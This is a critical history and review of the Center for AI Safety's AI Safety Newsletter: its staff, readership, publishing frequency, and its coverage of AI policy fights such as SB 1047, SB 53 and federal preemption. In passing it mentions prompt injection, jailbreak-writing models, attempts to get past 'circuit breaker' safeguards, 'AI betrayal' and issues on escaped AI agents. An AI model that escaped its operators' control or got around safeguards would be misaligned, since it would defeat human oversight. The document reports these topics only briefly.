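# The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter

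## The newsletter, its writers and its readers

The AI Safety Newsletter is a free email publication about artificial intelligence and its risks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, has published it since April 2023 and reached issue 86 on 24 November 2026. Each issue summarises recent news for readers without technical training, covering new AI models, laws and court cases, disputes between companies and governments, and safety research. CAIS does some of that research and lobbies for some of those laws, so the writers often report on matters their employer is involved in.

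Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist, and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in 2022. Its home page, the Center for AI Safety's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, lists three tasks: safety research, training and supporting other safety researchers (which CAIS calls "field-building"), and advocacy for safety standards. The research includes HarmBench, a set of tests for whether a model will help with harmful requests. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), a year-in-review issue, the American and British AI safety institutes used HarmBench to test one of Anthropic's Claude models before its release. CAIS's field-building includes lending out a computing cluster that had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers by the end of 2024. CAIS does much of its lobbying through a linked organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, which started work in 2024. The fund co-sponsored SB 1047,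 a California bill on catastrophic AI risks that the governor vetoed, and pressed Congress for $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2026, CAIS hired Devin Kim, formerly of Elon Musk's xAI, as president, kept Hendrycks as executive director, and opened a Frontier Security Institute to work with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026).

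### What an issue contains

CAIS publishes the newsletter on Substack, a platform for email newsletters, and pays for it with donations. In *CAIS Publications*, it promises "no ads and no paywall". The greeting at the top, which has hardly changed since the first month, names the publisher and includes the line "No technical background required." Two or three stories usually follow, but issue 61 covered only the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, and issue 63 covered only a California bill.

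Most paragraphs open with a short phrase or sentence in bold that states the point, so a reader in a hurry can get the story from the bold text. Shortening the point this way can make it less accurate. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, from March 2026, a paragraph on job cuts begins "Layoffs affect almost half of some companies." The largest cut it reports is 40%, at the payments company Block. Meta's planned cut was about 20% and Atlassian's was 10%.

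"In Other News" follows the main stories and lists one-sentence items with links under the headings Government, Industry and Civil Society. Issue 74 of the *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) had fifteen of these items. The sorting is loose, and that issue listed a lawsuit by the state of Florida and a Google product trial under "Civil Society". The newsletter's last paragraph points to the Center for AI Safety's other work, including its textbook, its course and its paper on superintelligence strategy.

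Issues have become shorter. On the forums where CAIS posts copies, the estimated reading time for a typical issue fell from about six minutes in 2023 to about four in 2025. An audio version is available on Spotify, Apple Podcasts and other platforms. The Play Podcasts directory entry *AI Safety Newsletter* listed 78 episodes by May 2026, with a median length of 11 minutes. CAIS also uses the feed for readings of some of its other publications, so episodes and issues do not match one to one.

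### The ML Safety Newsletter

Hendrycks has a second newsletter, the ML (machine learning) Safety Newsletter, which is older than CAIS and is for people who build and study AI models. Reletter's *ML Safety Newsletter*, an entry in a newsletter directory, listed it as five years old in mid-2026, which puts its start in about 2021. By mid-2026 it had published only 18 issues, while the AI Safety Newsletter had published more than 70 in three years. Issue 17 came out in November 2025 and issue 18 in January 2026, and issue 19 had not appeared four months later.

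The newsletter covers research papers and has nothing on elections or court cases. Issue 14 explained CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that protects AI agents against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. Issue 18 covered a new type of language model that is unusually good at writing jailbreaks, prompts that bypass another model's safeguards.

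The AI Safety Newsletter and the ML Safety Newsletter cover some of the same research differently. In October 2025 CAIS and the company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, a test of whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video game design. Issue 65 of the AI Safety Newsletter explained to general readers why earlier tests had revealed little about AI's effect on the economy. Three weeks later the ML Safety Newsletter used the index as a measurement, reporting the agents' success rate of 2.5% of projects alongside a score of 57% on tests of general intelligence.

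The Center for AI Safety directs readers of its *AI Safety Newsletter* to the more specialist ML Safety Newsletter. The *AI Safety Newsletter*'s Substack recommendations page lists the ML Safety Newsletter first, "For highly technical safety news", and the notes to each audio episode link to it. Hendrycks posts copies of both newsletters to LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. Alice Blair writes the ML Safety Newsletter with Hendrycks, and Blair's name is also on issues 70, 77 and 79 of the *AI Safety Newsletter*.

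### Writers and editors

Akash Wasil posted the first issue of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS)'s *AI Safety Newsletter* on 10 April 2023 to the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Zhang posted the second and third issues, and CAIS used its own account from the fourth. The forum copies keep the first year's bylines. Wasil, Hendrycks and Aidan O'Gara, a student and CAIS intern, signed most of the early issues. Wasil's name last appears on issue 8, at the end of May. O'Gara's appears until at least issue 33, in April 2024. From issue 18 it comes before Hendrycks's, which may mean that O'Gara was by then doing most of the writing.

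Corin Katzke, a researcher on AI governance, had his first byline in issue 16 in July 2023 and became the longest-serving of the later writers. Alexa Pan joined with issue 33. Andrew Zeng, a Stanford student, and Julius Simonelli, who posts on the forum as Julius, both had bylines in issues 42 and 44 in late 2024. In spring 2025, Reletter's *AI Safety Newsletter* page still listed all four alongside O'Gara and Hendrycks.

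Katzke said goodbye to readers in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, dated 24 September 2025. The note said that Katzke was going to law school and would keep writing about AI in a personal newsletter, *Conditionals*. The note ended with an advertisement for a new writer, which CAIS repeated in October. Issues 68 to 70, in February and March 2026, also advertised for an editor.

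The earliest issue with Laura Hiscott's byline is *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, published on 24 March 2026 and written by Blair, Hiscott and Dan H (Hendrycks's name on the forums). Hiscott's byline is also on every issue from 73 to 86. Hiscott already worked for CAIS. AI Frontiers' *Laura Hiscott* lists articles from 2025 and describes Hiscott as a staff writer for AI Frontiers, CAIS's magazine of expert commentary. Among the earlier newsletter writers, O'Gara and Zeng were students and Katzke came from policy research, while Hiscott studied physics and has spent more than six years in science communication. According to Physics World's *Laura Hiscott*, Hiscott was that magazine's reviews and careers editor in 2021–2022.

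Hiscott also does research for CAIS. One of the three main stories in issue 74 covered a CAIS paper on "AI betrayal", the danger that an adversary secretly turns an organisation's AI systems against it. The newsletter disclosed that CAIS had published the paper, but not that Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks were among its authors. The same issue has a clearer editing error, since its introduction lists the stories from issue 73.

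How much Hendrycks contributes to the newsletter is hard to establish. His name is on nearly every issue whose byline survives, from the second to the eighty-sixth, and the LessWrong copies are posted from his account. As he is the director of CAIS, his byline could mean anything from rewriting each draft to approving the list of topics, and CAIS does not explain which. The newsletter's About page, *Why subscribe?*, contains only Substack's standard text, with no masthead or editorial policy. CAIS also employs an associate editor, Jakub Kraus, who used to write a weekly newsletter for another advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy. His Lawfare author biography, *Jakub Kraus*, does not link the CAIS job to any particular publication.

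### From weekly to fortnightly

CAIS at first described the newsletter as weekly. It published 21 issues between 10 April and 5 September 2023, about one a week, and then published less often.

| Year | Issues | Numbers | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from 10 April) | 28 | 1–28 | 9 to 10 days |
| 2024 | 17 | 29–45 | about 3 weeks |
| 2025 | 22 | 46–67 | about 17 days |
| 2026 (to 24 November) | 19 | 68–86 | about 17 days |

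The averages hide some unevenness. In the spring of 2025 the newsletter was close to weekly again, with six issues between 15 April and 28 May. After Katzke left it slowed down, and readers got a single issue between 17 December 2025 and 13 March 2026, during the search for an editor. Since 21 July 2026 it has come out every second Tuesday without a miss, the most regular stretch since its first weeks. (The numbers themselves are slightly unreliable. The audio feed has two episodes numbered 63, and the second of them is issue 64 on LessWrong.)

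### How many people read it

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has given few figures for the newsletter's readership. In December 2024 it reported more than 24,000 subscribers and said the number had tripled during the year, which implies about 8,000 at the start. On 29 May 2026 the newsletter's sign-up page gave the number as "Over 23,000". The two figures may not count quite the same thing, and CAIS may have removed dead addresses in between. Still, the growth of 2024 did not continue over the next seventeen months, even though AI became a far bigger public subject.

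Likes on Substack, however, have risen. Issues 46 to 49 of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, from early 2025, had 17 to 24 likes each when Reletter recorded them that spring. Issues 75 to 86 have 16 to 56 each in the newsletter's archive, with an average of about 35. The four highest counts are for consecutive issues, 78 to 81, which covered escaped AI agents, cyberattacks and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. The lowest is for issue 85, on the US midterm elections. The newest issues have had less time to gather likes, and all the counts are small, since even 56 likes is about one for every 400 subscribers. The audience seems somewhat keener but about the same size.

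Interest in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* faded early on the Effective Altruism Forum, where members vote posts up or down. The first five issues, published in 2023, scored between 35 and 60 points. The ninth, eight weeks after the launch, scored 12. Issues 36 to 44, from May to December 2024, averaged about 10, and one from October 2025 got 8. Scores were similarly low on LessWrong, where the copies Dan H posted from March 2025 to March 2026 got between 5 and 10.

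These scores are a poor guide to readership, because they fell to their low level before the subscriber list tripled. They are probably low because forum members reward original work and had already seen most of the news. In June 2024, issue 37 got 15 points on the Effective Altruism Forum. Three days later Katzke, one of the newsletter's writers, posted an essay there on the strategy of AI governance, which got 77.

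### Recommendations and reviews

Independent opinion of the newsletter is scarce, and most of it comes from directory entries. The most useful is *Media channels* (2026), a page of AISafety.com, a guide for newcomers to the field. It lists the AI Safety Newsletter as one of thirteen newsletters among more than seventy sources, which also include the ML Safety Newsletter, AI Frontiers and Hendrycks's textbook. Bryce Robertson announced the page on LessWrong in March 2025, describing its contents as "our top recommended sources". This is a weak endorsement because it covers so many sources. The newsletter's entry gives no opinion of it, only its frequency ("every few weeks") and CAIS's line about technical background.

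An older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *List of AI safety newsletters and other resources*, describes the newsletter more warmly, recommending it as a way to keep up with the latest advances, "crafted by the experts at the Center for AI Safety". But the compiler says that some of the descriptions come almost word for word from the publishers' own websites, and this one reads like CAIS's advertising. Neither list compares the newsletter with its rivals or checks the accuracy of its reporting.

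## 2023 and 2024: the extinction statement, OpenAI's board and SB 1047

### The first issue

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published *AI Safety Newsletter #1* on 10 April 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out. The main story was about how many people feared AI. It cited a YouGov poll in which 46% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, and a Monmouth University poll in which 55% favoured a federal agency to regulate AI, like the one that approves drugs. It also quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said a bad outcome would be "lights out for all of us", along with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and a passage from Anthropic. The story's "Takeaway" was that the public, the experts and the companies' leaders were all worried and that "Many are calling for regulation." The Monmouth poll supports the claim about regulation for the public, but neither Altman, Hassabis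 nor Anthropic asks for regulation in the quoted passages, and Hassabis makes a general plea for care with powerful technologies.

The evidence about experts came from a 2022 survey of published AI researchers, in which 48% of respondents put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10% or more. CAIS likened this to half the engineers who built an aeroplane saying there is a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone on board, a comparison from an NBC interview.

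The comparison makes the survey sound firmer than it is. The 48% is a share of the people who replied, and the writers did not say how many replied or how many ignored the survey. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the share among all researchers could be well below half. Aircraft engineers can base an estimate on test flights and crash records, but nobody has records like that for extinction. The part of the question that CAIS quoted also has no time limit, while the passenger faces the risk immediately.

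The second story was about plugins, which let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use services such as Gmail. One paragraph began in bold with "Competition overrules safety concerns," but in the plain text the writers claimed only that OpenAI had probably put pressure on Anthropic. As evidence, they noted that Anthropic connected its model to Zapier, a service that links more than 5,000 apps, about a week after OpenAI announced plugins. The timing is weak evidence even for the milder claim, since Anthropic may have been planning the connection for months. Their better point was that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making AI follow human intentions, had warned against "scrambling to integrate LLMs everywhere" a week before the company did something very similar. OpenAI evidently went ahead despite the warning, but this doesn't show that competition was the reason.

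The third story, on a paper about jobs, is more careful. The writers reported an estimate that 80% of American workers could use language models for at least a tenth of their tasks, and added that the paper covered only what was technically possible.

### The statement on extinction risk

Eight weeks later, in *AI Safety Newsletter #9* (June 2023), CAIS reported on a one-sentence statement it had written, which said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists and public figures had signed it. CAIS identified itself as the author in the story's opening sentence.

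The story is still celebratory. CAIS called the signatories "a historic coalition", described their professions and countries, and listed the news organisations that had covered the statement. It quoted Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, who said his government was "looking very carefully at this".

The story quoted nobody who disagreed. A common objection to such warnings is that they draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. CAIS answered this objection without stating it, by writing that extinction was one of many urgent risks and backing two proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group that works on AI's present harms. The proposals were to make developers legally liable for damage their systems cause and to let people override an AI's decisions. This acknowledged the concerns of people focused on present harms, but a newcomer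 could have read the whole story without learning that some AI scientists thought extinction very unlikely.

By December CAIS was making larger claims for the statement. In its first year-in-review issue, *AISN #28* (2023), it wrote that the statement had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders" in the US and UK and had moved extinction risk inside the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. It cited Sunak's reply, an answer from the White House press secretary, and a speech in which the President of the European Commission quoted the statement in full. The same press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction a few months earlier. These examples show that leaders had noticed the statement and that their tone had changed, but not that any government made a different decision because of it.

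### OpenAI's board

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and four days later the company agreed to take him back. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and its legal duty was to make sure AI benefited humanity. Three weeks after the dismissal, CAIS set out "the known facts" in *AISN #27*.

The board had said Altman was not "consistently candid" with it but given no examples. Later reports said he had tried to play board members against each other to remove one of them, Helen Toner. Toner had co-written a paper that criticised OpenAI for speeding up the AI race with ChatGPT and praised Anthropic for holding back a model. After the dismissal, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, changed sides and joined the threat.

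The newsletter did not openly blame anyone. Its wording leaned against Altman, because it remarked that the announcement had no examples of "Altman's deception", which presumes that the deception happened. It also included Toner's reported remark that letting OpenAI collapse would be "consistent with the mission", which reflects poorly on the board. It ended by observing that OpenAI's governance was changing, but drew no lesson. It could have pointed out that the board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive but could not keep him out once the staff sided with him.

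CAIS's account doesn't mention Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive during the crisis, although it gives a paragraph to Toner's paper on safety. Shear said that the dismissal was not about AI safety, according to Quillette's *To Accelerate or Decelerate AI* (2023). CAIS also wrote, mistakenly, that Mira Murati, the first interim chief executive, "had resigned" within days. Quillette reported that the board replaced her. Murati resigned as OpenAI's chief technology officer in September 2024, which CAIS reported in issue 42.

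Some of what came out later helped the board's case. In February 2024 CAIS noted that Altman, who had told Congress that he had no equity in OpenAI, owned the company's venture capital fund. This raises a question about his candour with Congress, though not with the board. In May Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, argued in the *Economist* that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. By citing their essay that month, CAIS drew a lesson from the crisis that it had left out in December.

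### Voluntary promises

The essay fit an argument that CAIS had been making for ten months. In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, share safety information and mark AI-generated content. CAIS "strongly" supported the promises and commended the companies in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, published on its website. *AI Safety Newsletter #16* was also favorable but more critical. It pointed out that the companies had agreed to assess risks but not to take any particular action on the ones they found, and that promises "cannot replace legally binding obligations".

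Anthropic went further that September with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of its safety frameworks, which sorts models by level of danger and requires stronger precautions at each higher level. CAIS wrote in *AI Safety Newsletter #23* that Anthropic had not promised to avoid building dangerous models, only to improve its security and reduce the risks first. This left out the strongest part of the policy, a promise to stop scaling up models or delay their release whenever Anthropic could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic called this its "most notable" commitment in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. CAIS also objected that the policy would not stop a military from deliberately building dangerous AI, which is true but a lot to expect of a company's own policy.

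By spring 2024 the newsletter's tone was much harder. *AI Safety Newsletter #34* ran a headline that AI labs had failed to uphold their commitments to Britain's AI Safety Institute. The story was based on a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the institute access to their models before release. CAIS called this "a strong signal" that companies would drop safety promises that got in the way of business.

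It is unclear whether the companies had made the promise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another group that worries about catastrophic AI, had used the same Politico report in its newsletter. On 15 May, MIRI (2024) added a correction in which the writer said they were now "highly uncertain" about what the labs had promised and whether they had broken it. CAIS's story has no such correction.

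Sixteen technology companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May to write safety frameworks like Anthropic's. CAIS responded on 30 May in *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, under the headline "Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient". *AI Safety Newsletter #36* accepted that frameworks were useful as one defence among several, but argued that a company could break its framework without serious consequences and that the pursuit of profit would wear down even good intentions. It added that campaigners had little more to gain from asking for frameworks and should put most of their effort into binding law, starting with legal duties for chip designers and cloud computing firms.

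The issue omits almost all of the case for voluntary rules. A company can adopt them at once and revise them as it learns, a point Anthropic made in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which it expected to "evolve over time". A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries commented under the issue that a company that breaks a public promise looks untrustworthy to its staff and to regulators, and may face lawsuits for deceptive advertising or for misleading its shareholders. The reader added that in many industries voluntary rules were the first step towards laws. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Stein-Perlman (2024), in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, was tempted to call the Seoul agreement "the best possible commitment" short of a specific framework, but complained that hardly anyone checked what the companies' documents contained, and CAIS didn't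 check them in this issue.

Its main point holds despite these objections, and the reader who commented agreed with it. But CAIS did not tell readers of the May issue that its Action Fund was then trying to turn such promises into law in California.

### SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the CAIS Action Fund was one of the bill's three co-sponsors. In California, co-sponsors are outside groups that help a legislator develop and promote a bill.

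The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. According to the California State Assembly's summary, before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess the risks, take reasonable precautions and submit to outside audits. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers.

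CAIS first covered the bill two weeks after its introduction, in *AISN #31*. That early version was stricter than later ones, with a new state office called the Frontier Model Division and fines of up to 30% of a model's development cost. The issue explained the bill clearly and in detail. It quoted no opponents but named two weaknesses: companies would certify their own compliance, and the law would reach only developers in California. In August, CAIS contradicted the second point, writing that the bill would apply to every company doing business in the state.

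The August story, in *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, came out as the bill neared its final votes. In the introduction, the writers promised to cover "support from AI experts, opposition from the tech industry", and they divided the story that way. The supporters were the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. The main opponent was the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The writers gave one sentence to the firm's objections that the bill would stifle innovation, close small businesses and let China take the lead.

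The writers gave Wiener's reply two paragraphs and added that he "rightly" thought many critics had misunderstood the bill. Their one example was the fear that the shutdown rule would end open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. The rule applied only to copies still under the developer's control, so the correction was fair. But the only academics they mentioned among the bill's opponents were ones "who have received funding from a16z", as the firm is known, so readers of issue 40 could easily have concluded that scientists supported the bill and investors opposed it. Academic opposition was in fact wider. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, an opponent's article welcoming the bill's defeat, thanks Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize with Bengio and Hinton, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford.

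CAIS treated Anthropic more favourably. It listed the changes Anthropic wanted made to SB 1047, such as dropping the Frontier Model Division and limiting penalties where no harm had occurred. It then reported that a committee had passed "significant amendments" on 15 August, but did not say which of Anthropic's requests they included.

### Who paid for the polls

The newsletter also said in August that "public opinion favors SB 1047". It reported that 66% of California voters did not trust technology companies to put safety first and that 82% supported the bill's core provisions. It did not name the pollster or its client.

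Both figures match a memo by the polling firm David Binder Research, which found that 77% of likely voters supported the proposal at first and 82% did after hearing about its core provisions. CAIS almost certainly commissioned the poll. Wikipedia's article on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, attributes the 77% to a sponsor of the bill that works on "societal-scale risk", a phrase CAIS uses to describe its own mission.

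Other polls also came from interested parties. Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor, paid for a national YouGov poll and reported in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) that 80% of voters wanted the governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign the bill. By contrast, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported that voters preferred federal to state rules by two to one and worried about the bill's effect on jobs.

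The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found 59% for the bill and 20% against in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. It then designed a second poll with an economist who opposed the bill. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* (2024) still found 2.5 supporters for every opponent, and it is the most convincing of the polls because both sides helped write the questions. CAIS was therefore right that more voters supported the bill than opposed it. But its 82% figure was at the top of the range, and readers should have been told who had probably paid for that poll.

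### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

A month before the August issue, the online publication Pirate Wires (2024) accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest. He had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing and protecting AI models and launched publicly in July 2024, while he was campaigning for the bill. Pirate Wires argued that he could profit from a market the bill would create. The bill required outside audits, and Gray Swan's products could produce the data auditors would need.

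Hendrycks replied that the audits would only check whether companies had done what they said, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. He added that he was only an adviser. Brandon Gorrell, who wrote the article, was not persuaded and pointed out that Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". The article needed two corrections, on how the audits would work and on how the Action Fund became a co-sponsor.

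On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks was divesting his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and would stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company also said that it had no position on the bill and would not become an auditor. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, an account sympathetic to the sponsors, valued the stake at about $20 million. If that is right, Hendrycks gave up a large sum to end the argument. Divesting removed this financial motive for the rest of the campaign, but it doesn't settle whether he had a conflict before then, when he was already promoting the bill.

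CAIS did not mention Gray Swan in its August story, its report on the veto or its review of the year. The stake was gone by then, which is a reason to leave it out. But the omission looks worse because CAIS did mention the financial interests of people on the other side in its report on the veto.

### The veto

The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. *AI Safety Newsletter #42* covered the veto in only three paragraphs and quoted his main argument accurately. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and so might give the public "a false sense of security".

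They left out other parts of the veto message. Newsom also complained that the bill was not based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and promised that California would "not abandon its responsibility" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*). The promise mattered because California passed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier developers, a year later. Newsom had also signed some smaller AI bills, including one that requires companies to disclose information about their training data (Friedland, 2024, *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation, SB 1047*). Omitting these facts makes him seem more hostile to regulation than he was.

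CAIS quoted Wiener, who thought that "we are all less safe as a result", and reported that the investor Marc Andreessen, Reid Hoffman and Ron Conway had celebrated. It described Hoffman and Conway as major Newsom donors with "financial interests in AI companies". Those interests were relevant, but CAIS did not quote any of the three men or give their reasons. In August, CAIS had told readers that Anthropic had not yet commented on the amended bill. Anthropic then decided that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", as Aaronson noted in *In Support of SB 1047*, but CAIS left this out of its report on the veto, even though it supported CAIS's position.

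CAIS disclosed its role in SB 1047 whenever the bill was a main story in the newsletter, but not when it came up in passing.

| Issue | How SB 1047 appears | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 31 (February 2024) | Main story | A note at the end of the first paragraph |
| 34 (spring 2024) | An example of binding law | None |
| 36 (May 2024) | A link to an explanation of the bill | None |
| 40 (August 2024) | Main story | Part of a sentence in the third paragraph |
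| 42 (October 2024) | Main story | In brackets at the end of the first paragraph |

The August disclosure was easy to miss. The writers said that the "CAIS Action Fund" had co-sponsored the bill, but did not explain that CAIS was the Center for AI Safety, the newsletter's publisher. One reader, who admitted to skimming, had the impression that people at the organisation were involved in the bill, and commented that the newsletter should perhaps clarify this.

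### The year in review

CAIS often used ordinary issues to promote its own work. Issues 23, 34, 36, 40 and 42 each have a main story on a CAIS paper, course or textbook, and the writers named CAIS as the source each time. The last issue of 2024 is entirely about CAIS's work, and CAIS openly presented it as a special edition on what it had "been able to accomplish".

The research CAIS listed included "circuit breakers", which interrupt an AI model when it starts to produce dangerous material. Entrants in a competition with cash prizes needed 20,000 attempts to get past them. CAIS also described its launch event in Washington, where a senator and a congressman spoke, and printed Bengio's praise for its textbook.

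The passage on SB 1047 is the least careful. CAIS wrote that "a broad bipartisan coalition came together" behind the bill, and listed unions, artists and "77% of California voters" among its members. The 77% is a result from the David Binder Research poll, not a count of people who had joined a coalition, and CAIS again named neither the pollster nor the client. Its figures for phone calls to the governor and petition signatures repeat, almost word for word, a campaign press release quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist*. CAIS mentioned the veto only in the phrase "While ultimately vetoed", and closed the issue with a request for donations.

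## 2025: federal policy, state laws and OpenAI's restructuring

### Preemption in Congress and by executive order

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 left open whether states should regulate AI at all. In May 2025, House Republicans added to a tax bill a provision that would have barred states from doing so for ten years. This was an attempt at preemption, a federal rule that blocks or overrides state laws. CAIS covered the provision briefly in issue 55, *Trump Administration Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule, Allows Chip Sales to Gulf States*, and wrote that AI companies had argued for preemption ever since SB 1047 nearly became law. CAIS did not mention that its Action Fund had co-sponsored SB 1047.

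Issue 58, *Senate Removes State AI Regulation Moratorium*, covered the provision's defeat in the Senate. Senate budget bills may not contain general policy, so the provision's supporters turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the condition could cover only $500 million in new funds, not the $42.45 billion that Congress had already set aside. CAIS noted that states might have given up the smaller sum to keep regulating. A compromise on a five-year ban then collapsed, and the Senate, including Ted Cruz, who had pushed for the provision, voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

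CAIS explained the procedure well but didn't explain why supporters wanted the ban. S&P Global reported that they said it would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The worry had some basis, since Tene wrote in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* that state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills. CAIS named several prominent Republicans who opposed the ban and linked to an article against it.

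In the autumn, House leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill, and someone leaked a draft executive order with the same aim. CAIS reported both in issue 66, *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*, and cited a poll in which 57% of voters opposed using the defence bill this way and 19% supported it. It named the organisations behind the poll, which it had not done for polling on SB 1047.

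The defence bill went ahead without preemption, but President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December. In issue 67, *Trump's preemption executive order*, CAIS headed its story "Executive Order Blocks State AI Laws", though it correctly explained a few lines later that the order "cannot unilaterally override state laws". Trump instead directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge those laws, the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money from states with offending laws, and White House advisers to draft a national law.

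CAIS mentioned that the signed order differed from the leaked draft, but not how. One difference was a concession that the planned national law would leave alone state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. The draft had no such exemptions, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025). CAIS listed the exemptions without saying that they were new. Gibson Dunn also advised companies to watch how aggressively the Federal Trade Commission would treat obeying a state AI law as a possible violation of federal law. CAIS mentioned the commission's task but not the risk to companies that comply with state laws. When it described the draft in issue 66, CAIS said a similar task would go to the Federal Communications Commission, which was probably a mistake.

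The story summarised the order's purpose fairly but quoted neither supporters nor opponents. It left out, for example, the California governor's office's response, *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). CAIS was surprisingly critical of its own side, writing that state bills had used up time and political capital "only to be vetoed or passed in diluted form", and that the public fights had hardened opposition from the industry and the White House. The story could usefully have mentioned that CAIS's Action Fund had helped to lead one of those fights in 2024.

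### SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 53, one of the diluted bills, in September 2025. CAIS made the bill the main story of issue 63, *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, and called it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

The bill addresses catastrophic risks, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. CAIS explained that frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a risk assessment with each new frontier model. Every three months, they would also have to send the state's emergency office an assessment of the risks from models they use internally. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. They could not lie about catastrophic risks or punish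 employees who manage those risks for speaking up, and they could be fined up to $1 million per violation.

CAIS wrote that California had dropped the shutdown controls and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, but did not mention that it had also dropped liability. SB 53 does not make large developers liable for the harm their models cause, and Senator Wiener ended one announcement of the changes with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The omission is odd because in May CAIS had described SB 1047 as a bill that would make companies liable.

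The story included Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 but no opponents or arguments against it. CAIS attributed the veto of SB 1047 to "pressure from national Democratic leadership and industry lobbying". It did not repeat Newsom's stated reason, which it had quoted in 2024, and it again left out the Action Fund's part in SB 1047.

Newsom then signed SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's rival newsletter listed the signing among its main news in *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The CAIS newsletter had described what the bill required, but did not report the signing in any of its four remaining issues of 2025. Issue 64, *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms*, mentioned that OpenAI had subpoenaed a lawyer at Encode, a nonprofit that had worked on SB 53, but not that the bill was now law.

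### The AI Action Plan and chip exports

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Most of its several dozen policies were meant to speed up AI, for example by making it easier to get permits for data centres. In issue 60, *The AI Action Plan*, CAIS covered this main agenda in one paragraph and concentrated on safety. It praised eight policies, including research into how models work internally, government testing for national security risks, and technology to check where exported chips end up. CAIS called the eight together "a great step in the right direction".

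CAIS was less fair to the plan in the bold phrases that introduced its concerns. One was "The plan does not want state AI legislation." In the passage CAIS quoted underneath, the White House proposed to withhold federal AI funding from states with "burdensome" rules, but also not to interfere with their right to pass "prudent laws". CAIS made a better point in the plain text, that people will disagree about which rules are burdensome. Another bold phrase was "The plan forgoes AI nonproliferation", although CAIS had just praised the plan for stronger enforcement of export controls. CAIS quoted the plan and Democrats in Congress who criticised it, but no supporters from outside the administration.

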